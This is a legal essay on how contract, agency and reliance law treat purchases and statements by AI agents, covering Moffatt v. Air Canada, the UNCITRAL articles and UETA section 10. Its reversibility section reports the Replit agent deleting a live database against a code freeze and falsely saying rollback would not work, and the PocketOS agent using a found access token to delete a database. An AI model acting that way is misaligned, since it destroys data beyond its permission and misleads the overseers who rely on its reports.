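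An AI agent has no beliefs that the law recognises, and it also cannot be a legal agent under the Restatement. On a literal reading, the workshop's software would therefore lack actual authority even to order a $450 extractor. The order still binds the workshop because the law treats it as the workshop's own act, carried out with a tool.

Courts could apply the doctrine by analogy. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists agency law as one of two possible routes to attribution when an AI system has more autonomy than a mere tool. A court might replace the agent's belief with what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. In Proskauer's best example, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians, which no sensible human assistant would have taken the request to mean.

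This version of actual authority would be useful in a dispute between the workshop and the software's provider over the quality of the agent's work. It is less suitable for a dispute with the dealer. The dealer would bear the risk of an instruction it never saw unless it could prove apparent authority, which depends on what the workshop led the dealer to believe.

Engineers may be able to make the instruction visible to the retailer. Under a proposal published in Fortune (2026), the retailer would check a purchase at checkout against a digitally signed record of what the user had authorised. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also discusses protocols that tell other parties how far an agent's authority extends. Such a check should block the $740 order before a dispute arises. A payment card with a $500 limit would provide much of the same protection.

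### Approving the order afterwards

Ratification lets a principal adopt an act that an agent had no authority to perform. DeMott, the lead drafter of the Restatement, describes it in *Ratification* as the principal's unilateral expression of assent, which binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised all along.

Suppose again that a human buyer ordered the extractor. The manager reads the invoice, complains, and installs the machine. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) treats accepting the benefit of an obligation while knowing about it as tacit ratification, and other states have similar rules. The manager also can't keep the machine and pay only $500, because California authorities in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* bar a principal from splitting the transaction that way.

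The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events, so a manager who installs the extractor before seeing the price has not yet ratified the purchase.

Ratification fits software badly because it applies to acts by someone else. The California Supreme Court has defined it as adopting an act purportedly done on one's behalf "by another person". If the AI agent is the workshop's tool, no other person acted, so the workshop has nothing to ratify. Keeping the extractor is still evidence that the workshop agreed to the deal, and it makes a later claim of mistake less convincing.

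The two approaches differ most when the manager objects straight away:

| What happens | With a human buyer | With an AI agent as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The order is for $450 | Actual authority binds the workshop | The order binds the workshop as its own act |
| The order is for $740 and the manager objects at once | The order binds the workshop only if the buyer had apparent authority | The order binds the workshop unless it has a defence, such as mistake |
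| The order is for $740 and the manager knowingly keeps the extractor | Ratification binds the workshop | The order binds the workshop, and keeping the extractor weakens any defence |

The tool approach is therefore better for the dealer. It also gives the workshop a reason to enforce its spending limit in the software or at the bank, instead of relying on an instruction in a prompt.

### Who is the deployer?

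So far the workshop has been the obvious deployer, but several companies usually shape what an AI agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, distinguishes four roles. A trainer produces the model, a host sets its system instructions, a developer wraps it in further prompts and tools, and a user gives it a task. Any of them might have caused the $740 order, and an outsider without internal logs may be unable to tell which one did. The developer, for example, might have told the agent to treat budgets as rough targets.

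The dealer does not need to find out who caused the error, because under article 7 the relevant person is the one who used the system to buy the extractor. UNCITRAL wants courts to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Possible factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The software companies had more control over how the agent worked, but the workshop is the buyer because it set the agent the task and received the extractor.

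Article 7 does not settle who ultimately pays. The workshop may have a claim against the provider, but Proskauer notes that providers' terms often disclaim responsibility and may require the user to cover claims against the provider. Attribution also does not depend on who operates the system, so a provider that runs the agent on its own servers does not become the buyer for that reason alone.

The question is harder when the provider has its own interest in the purchase. Proskauer imagines a developer that programs its tool to favour a particular retailer even when the user could get better value elsewhere. UETA's comment places intention in both the programming and the use of a machine, which works well only if the programmer and the user want the same thing. If the agent buys the extractor from a favoured dealer, the workshop still wanted an extractor and is still the natural buyer. If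 the agent adds an unrequested maintenance plan because the provider earns a commission, the workshop could argue that the provider was the one using the system for that purpose. The factors allow this argument, but it might not succeed.

*Agents Aren't Agents* also describes cases where the user is not the deployer. If a traveller asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight under $300, the agent works for the airline and the traveller is a third party. Under the Model Law, an "action" can be an input as well as an output, so the request is the traveller's action and the confirmation is the airline's.

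In another of the paper's examples, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent. The paper rejects the idea that the software could be LitAI's subagent, since a subagent must be answerable to the author and put the author's interests first. If the software accepts a publisher's offer, Article 7 attributes the acceptance to LitAI, and ordinary agency law then determines whether LitAI had authority to bind the author. UNCITRAL expressly leaves agency law in place for this kind of case.

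The same care is necessary within a corporate group. If the furniture maker's workshop company and shop company share one purchasing agent, the name on the software licence does not show which company bought the extractor. Each order should name the buyer, and the system should block any order that does not.

### Quotations and non-binding letters

Suppose a customer asks the furniture maker's sales agent the price of twelve chairs. If the agent answers "about £2,400, depending on the fabric", it has given an estimate. If it answers "£2,400 in oak, delivered by 1 May, reply yes to order", the customer can complete a contract by replying yes. The second message should count as a commitment as soon as the agent sends it, even if the company could still withdraw the offer before the customer replies.

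The word "quotation" at the top of either message would not determine whether it is an offer, because a record's effect depends on its context. The scope of the Model Law does not distinguish the messages either. UNCITRAL counts negotiations as part of forming a contract, so the Model Law can cover both messages, although only one gives the customer something to accept.

Letters of intent need a similar reading. A furniture maker's agent might send a timber yard a "non-binding" letter about a year's supply that also promises not to negotiate with other yards for thirty days. The label is good evidence that the company has not agreed to buy the timber, but weaker evidence that it is free to negotiate with other yards, because UETA defines an agreement as the parties' bargain "in fact", which depends on all their language and the circumstances. A company that lets an agent send such letters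 should have a lawyer settle the wording first.

### Clicked terms and changes to a contract

Even a very simple system can make commitments when it accepts terms of use. UETA's drafters say that a visitor who enters a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything may create no legal relationship. If she clicks "I agree" to a rule against commercial use and then downloads the information, they think the rule should bind her; the click can also count as her signature.

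The National Consumer Law Center stresses that a click creates a contract only if state contract law recognises the agreement and the click expresses an intention to agree. The party that wants to enforce the terms has to prove its case.

At its lowest setting, the furniture maker's purchasing system only reads price lists. But if a timber yard requires visitors to click "I agree" before seeing its list, and the system clicks, the company may have accepted a contract while its purchasing staff thought the system was only reading prices. Any agent that browses widely will encounter many such buttons. A registry designer could reasonably exempt ordinary access terms that involve no payment, but a company lawyer would still want to know which terms the agent had accepted.

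Agents can also alter contracts that humans made. Article 2 of the Model Law includes modification and termination, and UNCITRAL counts the use of remedies that the parties agreed in advance as performance. The Model Law covers an insurer's system that rejects a claim and a buyer's system that chooses the place of delivery. An agent with no power to sign new contracts might still agree to a price rise, cancel a delivery or pay an invoice. In Patel's example, a procurement agent places a routine order after the supplier has changed its terms to limit its liability, and no human reviews the new wording. An agent limited to existing suppliers can therefore still change the deployer's obligations.

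An agent can also cost its deployer money by failing to act. If an agent manages subscriptions and misses a cancellation date, the contract may renew for a year. The obligation comes from the original contract, but the deployer gave the agent the job of preventing the renewal, so a sensible rule would cover that job.

### When human approval is only a formality

If a buyer approves two hundred orders in a morning without opening them, there is little doubt that the company must pay. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) would allow a contract with no human review at all. The approval matters for classification because the company may describe the system as only drafting orders.

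If a buyer clicks to approve an order before it goes out, the click is part of how the company makes the contract. A click afterwards may be an attempt to ratify the order, which requires knowledge of the material facts. A buyer who clicks carelessly may lack that knowledge, so a careless click is much better evidence that the company made the contract than that it ratified the order.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends that providers let customers review and correct a transaction before it becomes final. A customer who has that chance and doesn't use it has arguably adopted the transaction. But *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can demand approvals after the agent has acted and then present a harmful result as the user's own decision. The paper also argues that people probably can't review every step, since avoiding that work is the reason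 to use an agent.

Both points are persuasive, and which is stronger depends on the quality of the review. The buyer has a real chance to stop a bad order if the screen shows the seller, the total price and any unusual terms, but not if it shows only "Approve 200 items?" The company's lawyer can check how long approvals take, how often the buyer rejects an order, and whether rejecting an order stops it from going out. It would also help to add a few obviously wrong orders to the queue, such as one for four thousand planks instead of four hundred, and see whether the buyer catches them.

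If the buyer misses most bad orders, the system is in practice placing the orders, and the company should classify it that way. A low rejection rate alone would not justify that classification, since a good system may produce few bad orders.

### Should commitment be the main test?

Commitment is a good candidate for the main test. It separates a timber order from a message saying the office is closed, which the reach test cannot do. It still covers a loan between sister companies and a wage settlement with an employee. Lawyers already know how to identify offers, acceptances and changes to contracts. The company can assess most of an agent's powers in advance by checking whether it can send orders, accept terms or make payments. The test also leads to a responsible person, because somebody must be on the other side of the contract.

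The test should cover actions that would ordinarily create, change or end an obligation, whether or not a court later upholds their effect in a particular case. A court may take years to decide whether the $740 order was binding, but a registry needs an answer before the agent starts work. And if the court released the workshop from the order, the test applied literally would imply that the agent had never been an economic actor, even though the dealer had shipped an extractor and spent years in litigation.

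Even with that adjustment, the test misses harm that involves no contract. In one scenario in *Agents Aren't Agents*, LitAI's software makes defamatory claims about rival authors while pitching a client's manuscript. Those claims can harm the rivals even though they have no contract with LitAI or its client. A lender's agent that wrongly turns away a borrower also causes harm without committing the lender to anything.

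Defenders of the test can reply that other laws deal with defamation and unfair lending, and that a rule about economic actors need not cover every injury. That is a fair answer for the rival authors, who were not dealing with the agent, but it is less satisfactory for people who were. Suppose the purchasing system sends the timber yard a message that the furniture maker will "almost certainly" need four hundred planks in March. The yard reserves the timber and turns away another customer, but the order never comes. The yard has lost a sale, even though the furniture maker may not have promised to buy anything.

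## Does someone else rely on what the system says or does?

Under the reliance test, an AI agent is an economic actor when somebody outside the deployer reasonably acts on what the agent says or does, even if nobody has signed, offered or accepted anything. The timber yard relies on the agent in this way when it reserves four hundred planks for the furniture maker and turns away another customer.

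If the furniture maker had ordered the planks and then refused them, the yard could normally claim the profit it expected from the order. If the furniture maker only misled the yard, the loss is whatever the yard gave up by believing the message, which here is the profit on the sale it turned away. A yard that received the same message but had no other customer that month would have lost nothing.

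Courts can compensate such a loss without a contract. A careless false statement may amount to negligent misrepresentation. Under promissory estoppel, American courts may also enforce a promise that never became a contract, if the person who made it should have expected the other side to act on it and refusing to enforce it would be unjust. English courts generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defence, so an English timber yard could not easily base a claim on it.

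The yard would have difficulty under either rule. A message that the furniture maker will "almost certainly" need the planks is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise and harder to prove false. The yard's best argument may be that the message implied that the forecast was based on something like a production plan, when the system had only extrapolated from last March's orders.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

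The best-known case about relying on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the rule on the page it linked to, customers could not apply after travelling.

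Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The following February, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

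Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one part against another. Relying on the statement also cost Moffatt money, because they would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

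The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The tribunal made two ten-dollar errors in its calculation, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so its own method should have produced damages of C$670.88.

The measure of damages is a little odd for a reliance case. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt might have stayed home or applied for the reduced fare before flying. Rivers awarded the difference in fares, which is what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot's statement had been true. That comes close to enforcing the statement as a promise.

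The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm Lerners LLP. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on terms in its tariff without producing them. A better-prepared airline might have had a contractual defence. Hedley (2024), in an email to a discussion list on the law of obligations, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

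The case also concerned only the deployer. In National Magazine, the commercial litigator Meghan Bridges called a provider's duty of care the "big unanswered question", because a customer like Moffatt has no contract with the company that built the chatbot.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 a Chinese court rejected a claim based on a chatbot's promise. A user, Liang, had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer included false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot said the campus existed and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang supplied admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

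Song and Wu's Chinese newspaper report, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), explains why the court held that the promise did not bind the company. The chatbot was not a legal person, so it could not be the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used it to convey any such promise and had never indicated that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. Social and commercial custom also gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) adds that the company had displayed conspicuous warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. Liang also failed to prove any loss.

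This result is compatible with *Moffatt*. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, on the website where the airline sold tickets. The Chinese company had no special knowledge of the university, and few people would expect it to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus. Liang was already disputing the answer when the promise appeared.

A German case from 2026 is closer to *Moffatt*. The law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on a cosmetic treatment company's website chatbot. Someone asked the chatbot whether the company's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered to book an appointment, though neither director held that qualification.

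Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate company material, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The court ruled entirely in favor of the consumer association that had sued. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of communicating with patients and held that the company had enough control over it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a keyword filter.

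German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial conduct that is likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Likely reliance was therefore enough, and no patient had to prove they had booked an appointment because of the chatbot's answer. The ruling was not yet final in June 2026, and CMS notes that the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

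On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had falsely linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. The court attributed the statements to Google. Heaton's *You can't blame the AI* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

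The publishers complained that other people might believe the summaries. The publishers had not relied on the summaries themselves. The reliance test protects the reader of a false statement more than the person it is about.

### Apparent authority and estoppel

A counterparty can also rely on its belief that an agent has permission to make a deal. If the principal caused that belief, a human agent can have apparent authority, even for a deal the principal did not allow.

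Suppose the furniture maker employs a human buyer who may spend no more than £5,000, and the buyer orders £8,000 of oak. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the timber yard must first point to something the company said or did that suggested the buyer had authority. The title "head of purchasing" or a year of paid invoices for similar orders might be enough. The yard must also have reasonably believed that the buyer had authority. That is easy to show for oak, but it would be harder if the buyer had ordered £8,000 of roofing slate.

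Finally, the yard must be able to trace its belief in the buyer's authority to something the company said or did. The argument fails if the yard relied only on the buyer's own claim. Likewise, an AI agent cannot create authority by sending the message "I am authorised to spend £50,000". The yard would need something from the furniture maker itself, such as a letter introducing the system or a history of paying for its earlier orders.

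Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the furniture maker lowers the buyer's limit on Monday without telling anyone outside the company, the yard may still be entitled to assume on Tuesday that the old limit applies. A company that changes an AI agent's spending limit should consider which suppliers know about the old one.

Estoppel can make a company liable even if it never indicated that the system had authority to act for it. Suppose a former contractor's software keeps ordering timber in the furniture maker's name. The company sees the confirmations arrive for a week and does nothing, and the yard cuts the timber. Under the Restatement, the company is liable if the yard had good reason to make a "detrimental change in position" because it believed the order was on the company's account. The company must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have failed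 to take reasonable steps to correct it despite knowing about it and knowing that it might lead others to act.

An estoppel claim requires the yard to have cut the timber, but apparent authority binds the company to the contract even if the yard has not started work.

### Does apparent authority reach software?

The Restatement describes apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor". That wording does not restrict "other actor" to persons, so the timber yard's lawyer could argue that an AI agent is one, even though it cannot be a legal agent.

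But "other actor" is more naturally read as another person. The phrase covers people who have apparent authority without being agents, such as a former employee whose dismissal nobody announced. The Restatement's rule on capacity also refers to "any person" whom somebody may empower to affect another's legal relations, and its comments class computer programs as instrumentalities.

The yard may not need the doctrine. If the AI agent is a tool, its order is the furniture maker's own order, and a court can ask what a reasonable timber yard would have understood by it. The yard's beliefs are still relevant because they help show whether it should have noticed a mistake.

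The two approaches give different weight to the software's messages about its own authority. If a court treats the AI agent like a human agent, the message "I am authorised to spend £50,000" cannot on its own support apparent authority. If the court treats the agent as the furniture maker's tool, the message may count as the furniture maker's own statement, but the yard must first show that the furniture maker was using the software. A fraudster's program is not the furniture maker's tool, even if its messages say it represents the furniture maker.

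### A $900 part for $9

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 of the Model Law makes an exception to this. The other party is not entitled to rely on the system's action if the business could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the business did not expect it.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot by buying tickets. In article 8, "rely" has a special meaning. Someone relies on an action by asserting its legal effect, for instance by demanding delivery at the price a system offered.

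Suppose the Ohio workshop's dust extractor needs a new motor that normally costs $900. A supplier's AI sales agent offers the motor for $9, and the workshop's manager accepts.

The first condition depends on what the supplier could reasonably have expected when the agent made the offer, regardless of what the supplier actually expected. The type of transaction and the customs of the trade are among the relevant factors. If the agent had made the same error the week before and the supplier had left it running, the supplier would have trouble meeting this condition. In this example, the supplier had no such warning.

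The second condition concerns the workshop, whose manager buys machine parts and should know that $9 is an error. The case would be even clearer if the manager had emailed a colleague, "They've got the price wrong, order ten." Under article 8, the workshop could not demand the motor for $9, but it would not have to pay $900 either, because the article does not replace the mistaken price with the correct one.

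Suppose instead that the agent offers the motor for $810. The supplier may be just as surprised, since it may have told the agent never to give discounts. But a 10% discount is ordinary, so the workshop has no reason to suspect an error. The second condition isn't met, and the supplier can't use article 8 to get out of the sale, even though the same software fault could have produced both prices. A price of $450 would be harder to classify, because it could be a mistake or a clearance sale.

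If the workshop also uses an AI agent and nobody reads the $9 offer, no human at the workshop knows about the error when the agent accepts. A court can still ask what a reasonable buyer in the workshop's position would have known. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on how to infer a party's state of mind from its system's design and the circumstances in which it deployed the system, but left the matter to judges. The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* raised a related problem about trades between programs.

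A real mistake can be much harder to spot than a $9 motor. In 2026 BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer C$27,162.79 for their 2021 BMW X3. *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) explains that this was exactly what the customer still owed on the car. An employee withdrew the offer because the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price, but the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

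No court ruled on the offer, but it is a useful test of article 8's second condition. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, called it "quite a reasonable offer". The dealership could argue that a price matching the loan to the cent should have made the customer suspicious. But a dealer might deliberately offer to clear a customer's loan, so the match alone probably would not show that the customer should have known about the mistake.

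Article 8 is optional. During the drafting, some thought a separate rule unnecessary, and possibly harmful if it interfered with national contract law. The article's scope is also unusual for UNCITRAL, which generally tries to apply the same contract law whether people or machines make the contract. The article leaves existing rules on mistake in place, lets parties agree on a different allocation of risk, and does not specify who has the burden of proof.

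### What a seller can check

A seller's reasonable beliefs about a buyer's AI agent depend partly on what the seller can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has approved. A buyer who is present can approve the exact goods and price, while one who will be absent can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller can then compare the order with what the buyer signed.

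OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, from the same month, includes payment tokens limited to a particular seller, amount and period. Such a token can stop an excessive payment even if nobody at the seller checks the order.

A mandate with a $500 limit should have stopped the $740 order for the dust extractor. If the mandate had allowed $1,000, the dealer would have had good evidence of the workshop's own approval, instead of just the AI agent's word. A lower limit the manager typed into a private chat would then have mattered much less to the dealer.

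An order can match a signed mandate and still be mistaken or fraudulent. The user who got 101 two-packs of dog food might have set a spending limit high enough to cover them. A criminal with access to the user's device might produce a valid signature. And if a supplier offered a $900 motor for $9 by mistake, a mandate for up to $1,000 would not reveal the error, because the price is well within the limit.

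As these checks become common, courts may start to treat sellers who skip them as careless. That would be fair to a large retailer whose checkout can verify mandates automatically, but harsh on a small timber yard that takes orders by email. If the yard receives an order ten times the usual size, a phone call to the furniture maker should be enough. The yard could also look the agent up in a registry, if registries become widely available.

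### When the deployer blames the software

Some legislators have started to bar companies from arguing that they are not responsible because their AI system acted by itself. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

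Under the section, the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so liability is not automatic. If a Californian timber yard sued over the forecast of four hundred planks, the furniture maker could not argue that its AI agent had sent the message autonomously, but it could argue that the yard should have waited for an order, or that the other customer would have gone elsewhere anyway.

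Article 10 of the Model Law has a similar purpose in contracting. Unless other law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover failure to perform a contract and breaches of consumer and data protection law. The drafters had considered requiring the system's operator to make sure the system complied with the law. They dropped the idea as they shifted their focus to the contracting parties, since the operator may be a different company.

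Article 8 is consistent with article 10, even though it sometimes releases a business from what its system did. It excuses the supplier of the $9 motor because the workshop should have recognised the mistake, not merely because the supplier used software. At $810, article 8 does not excuse the supplier, though its software may have been just as autonomous.

These rules would have barred the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, or made it much harder to make, but the tribunal rejected it without them. The airline could still have argued under these rules that Moffatt should have read the linked page.

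### Can reliance mark the boundary?

The reliance test is a weak way to classify AI agents because it depends on facts the deployer may not know in advance. Air Canada could not know whether the person asking about bereavement fares was about to buy a ticket or was a journalist testing the chatbot. The furniture maker does not know whether the timber yard has another customer waiting. A registry designer cannot wait until somebody has acted on an agent's message before asking the company to register the agent.

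Reliance should be judged by what the deployer should expect, as it is under the German law on misleading statements. An airline whose chatbot answers questions about fares should expect some customers to rely on those answers when they book. The furniture maker should expect a supplier to plan around a forecast of its orders. The deployer can assess this before the system starts work, based on the system's job and the people it will communicate with. Whether a particular person relied on a particular message then matters only for compensation.

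The other main objection is that a company could remove its agent from the category with a disclaimer. Air Canada could put "Answers may be wrong, please do not rely on them" above the chat window and argue that any reliance was unreasonable. The Hangzhou ruling partly supports this objection, since the warnings helped show that the company had taken reasonable care.

A warning is less convincing when it contradicts what the company is using the system for. A company that sends customers to a chatbot for its prices and refund rules wants them to act on the answers, because otherwise they would have to call staff. A specific warning, such as "Only our bookings team can approve refunds", gives customers something definite to check and may properly limit what they can assume. A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help Moffatt identify which part of the answer is wrong. I would therefore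 give the system's job more weight than a general disclaimer when classifying the system, though a court might consider both when deciding who pays.

The test should also be limited to people who are dealing with the deployer or deciding whether to. Otherwise it would cover too many people, such as an investor who buys shares because of an automated market summary on a company's public website, or a visitor who copies a recipe from the site. With this limit, the test still covers the timber yard and Moffatt, but usually not someone who reads a public page for their own purposes.

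This limit leaves some people out. The Munich publishers had a serious complaint against Google but were not party to any dealing. The test also doesn't help a customer whom an AI agent wrongly scores as a poor credit risk, because it is the lender who relies on the score. Other laws on reputation and credit may protect these people.

Even among people dealing with the deployer, the harm from relying on a message can change quickly. If the furniture maker corrects its forecast within an hour, the timber yard may only have to put some planks back on sale, but by March the other customer may have bought timber elsewhere.

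## Can the action be undone?

Under the reversibility test, an AI agent is an economic actor when nobody can undo what it has done. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (TianPan.co, 2026) notes that developers give an agent tools for checking the weather, sending invoices, deleting customers and transferring money in one flat list that doesn't show which actions are hard to reverse. It also warns against sorting tools into just two groups, reversible and irreversible, because reversals differ in cost and completeness.

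"Irreversible" can mean at least three things. An action is technically irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, as when an agent wipes the only copy of a file. It is legally final if somebody could restore the earlier state but nobody has a right to insist on it. A timber yard that has sold oak to a furniture maker cannot demand it back because another customer offers more, even though a lorry could fetch it within the hour. An action may also be reversible only at a cost, such as the carriage and restocking fee for returning a heavy machine.

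Sometimes an action can be undone legally but not physically. Suppose a court finds that a contract for a wedding cake was void, but the guests have already eaten the cake. The contract has no legal effect, but the court can't restore the cake and can only order somebody to pay for it.

### Deleting a database and buying a drill

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

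The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack (2025), Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. So the deletion was reversible, and the agent was wrong. Replit's chief executive announced better rollback, automatic separation of test databases from live ones, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

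Even if the data had been lost permanently, the agent would have dealt with nobody outside Lemkin's project. The executives listed in the database might have had a complaint under data protection law, but the agent had not sold them anything, promised them anything or sent them a message.

A similar case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with the cloud company Railway. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that an AI agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete the live database. Customers had 48 hours to reverse deletions made through Railway's website, but the agent had used the programming interface, where deletion took effect immediately.

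In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost data on 13 April, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, reports that PocketOS was told much the same at first. Railway then restored the PocketOS data, apparently in full, and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

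The same command from the same agent therefore had no undo one week and a two-day undo window the next, because Railway had changed a setting. If reversibility separated tools from economic actors, that change alone would have turned the agent from an economic actor into a tool. The deployer also could hardly have classified the agent correctly in advance, since even the host's first answer about recovery was wrong.

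An action can be easy to reverse and still be a dealing with an outsider. Suppose the furniture maker's agent buys a £90 drill from an online shop that gives full refunds for 30 days. A clerk can undo the purchase by filling in a form and returning the drill. But the company has made a contract, the shop has packed and sent a drill, and somebody owes the shop £90 until the drill comes back.

Consumer law makes the result stranger, because in Britain and the European Union a consumer can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, while a company has no such right. At a shop that accepts returns only when the law requires it, the agent would be an economic actor when it bought a drill for the workshop and a tool when it bought the same drill for the owner's home, even though the two orders would look the same to the shop.

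### Section 10 of UETA

Section 10 of UETA has its own rule for undoing some changes and errors in electronic records that pass between the parties. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrates both with an order for widgets. It is a change if the buyer orders 100 and the buyer's computer turns the order into one for 1,000, and an error if the buyer means 100 but types 1,000.

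Sometimes the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching such problems. If only one of them follows it, and the procedure would have caught the problem, that party can avoid the effect of the faulty record.

The better-known rule, in paragraph 2, protects individuals who make mistakes when dealing with machines. Suppose a customer on the Ohio workshop's website wants four chairs but types forty, and the workshop's software accepts the order at once. She may escape the order because she made the error herself while dealing with another person's electronic agent, and that agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it.

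She must also meet three conditions once she learns of the error:

- She must promptly tell the workshop about it, and that she did not intend to be bound.
- She must take reasonable steps to return the chairs, following the workshop's reasonable instructions, or destroy them if it tells her to.
- She must not have used the chairs or received any benefit or value from them.

If she seats forty wedding guests on the chairs before complaining, she fails the last condition.

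Some benefits cannot be given back. A customer who buys a market report by mistake can delete the file, but under the drafters' comment, access to the information is itself a benefit that prevents the customer from undoing the purchase. The customer also cannot undo a purchase if the thing received changes in value before the first opportunity to return it, which would exclude many purchases of shares or cryptocurrency. The drafters worried that intermediaries might suffer if a customer could undo a transaction that the intermediaries could not.

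A seller can avoid the problem with a confirmation screen. If the customer sees "40 chairs, $6,000" and confirms the order, she has had a chance to correct the error, so paragraph 2 does not let her undo the order. The seller cannot exclude the rule in its terms, because section 10 does not let the parties vary it by agreement.

The right belongs to an "individual", whereas UETA uses "person" to include companies. The workshop itself therefore probably could not use paragraph 2 to escape an order that its manager mistyped.

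### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

Suppose instead that the customer tells her own AI agent to buy four chairs, and the agent orders forty. Many writers on AI shopping assume that section 10 protects her. The Future of Privacy Forum reads UETA as letting individuals avoid transactions made by their agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Stanford Law School describes a provision that lets customers reverse a transaction when the agent gave them no way to correct an error. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* presents UETA's rules on preventing and correcting errors as a response to unexpected mistakes by AI agents.

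The text is narrower, covering only a mistake that the individual personally made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* uses the same words. The customer typed nothing wrong, and the agent that made the error was her own. The official comment limits paragraph 2 to human error. Under the comment, a mistake by an electronic agent is a "system error", governed by any security procedure the parties agreed to or, failing that, by the law of mistake.

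There are two ways to defend the wider reading. One relies on the comment on section 9, under which a person's actions include those of her electronic agent. If the agent's order is her act, perhaps its error is her error too, as a slip on a keyboard would be. But this argument would erase the distinction between human error and system error in the comment on section 10.

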